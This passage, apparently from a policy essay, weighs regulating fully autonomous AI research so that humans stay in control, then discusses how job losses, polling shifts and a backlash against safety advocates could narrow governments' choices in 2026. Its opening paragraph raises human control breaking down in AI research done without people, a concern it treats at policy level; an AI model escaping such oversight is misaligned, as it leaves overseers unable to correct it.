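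A compromise is possible even here. In September 2026 Narayanan wrote that human control could break down in AI research done without people, and that such research was a better target for regulation than computing thresholds. He thinks enough human involvement would let people stay in control as AI improves. A rule requiring this involvement would apply to a few laboratories and not to ordinary users. It might also require little change for now, since even Anthropic rated none of its AI research as fully autonomous in August. But inspectors would need access to the laboratories and would have to tell real supervision from unthinking approval.

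### Politics could narrow the choice

These proposals assume that governments will still be able to choose carefully when they need to. Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, doubts this. He expects at least a few years between widespread use of human-level AI and the arrival of superintelligence. Decisions in that period could matter enormously, but AI may already have disrupted the politics needed to make them well.

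Widespread loss of office jobs would hit wealthy and politically active people in every region, who might demand a crackdown on AI or benefits that the government couldn't afford for long. Countries without access to the best AI might fall behind and feel pressure to attack before a rival became stronger. Legislators might face so many alarming events at once that they couldn't tell which ones mattered. Leicht therefore thinks detailed plans for superintelligence are mostly premature. He would rather work with unions and political parties to prepare for job losses, widen international access to AI, and make sure governments keep people who understand it.

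Events in autumn 2026 partly support him. AI became a much bigger political issue, but the immediate causes were the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, not mass unemployment. Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* reports a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. It also quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in a week as in the previous year, though AI still ranked 22nd out of 39 issues.

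A backlash followed quickly. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) described industry insiders and political groups promoting claims that people who warned about AI were part of a paid influence campaign. According to Johnston, the claims had persuaded several politicians and reached the White House. Amodei had seen something similar after the alarm of 2023 and 2024, and thought calls for extreme action without enough evidence had helped polarise the issue and produce gridlock.

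Waiting for better evidence therefore carries a risk that the simple threshold leaves out. A government might learn that it needed a measure only after the issue had become too partisan for the measure to pass. Or a frightened public might accept emergency controls that gave the executive far too much power. Either danger is a reason to act before the next crisis and adopt the audits and limits on AI control that both camps support.
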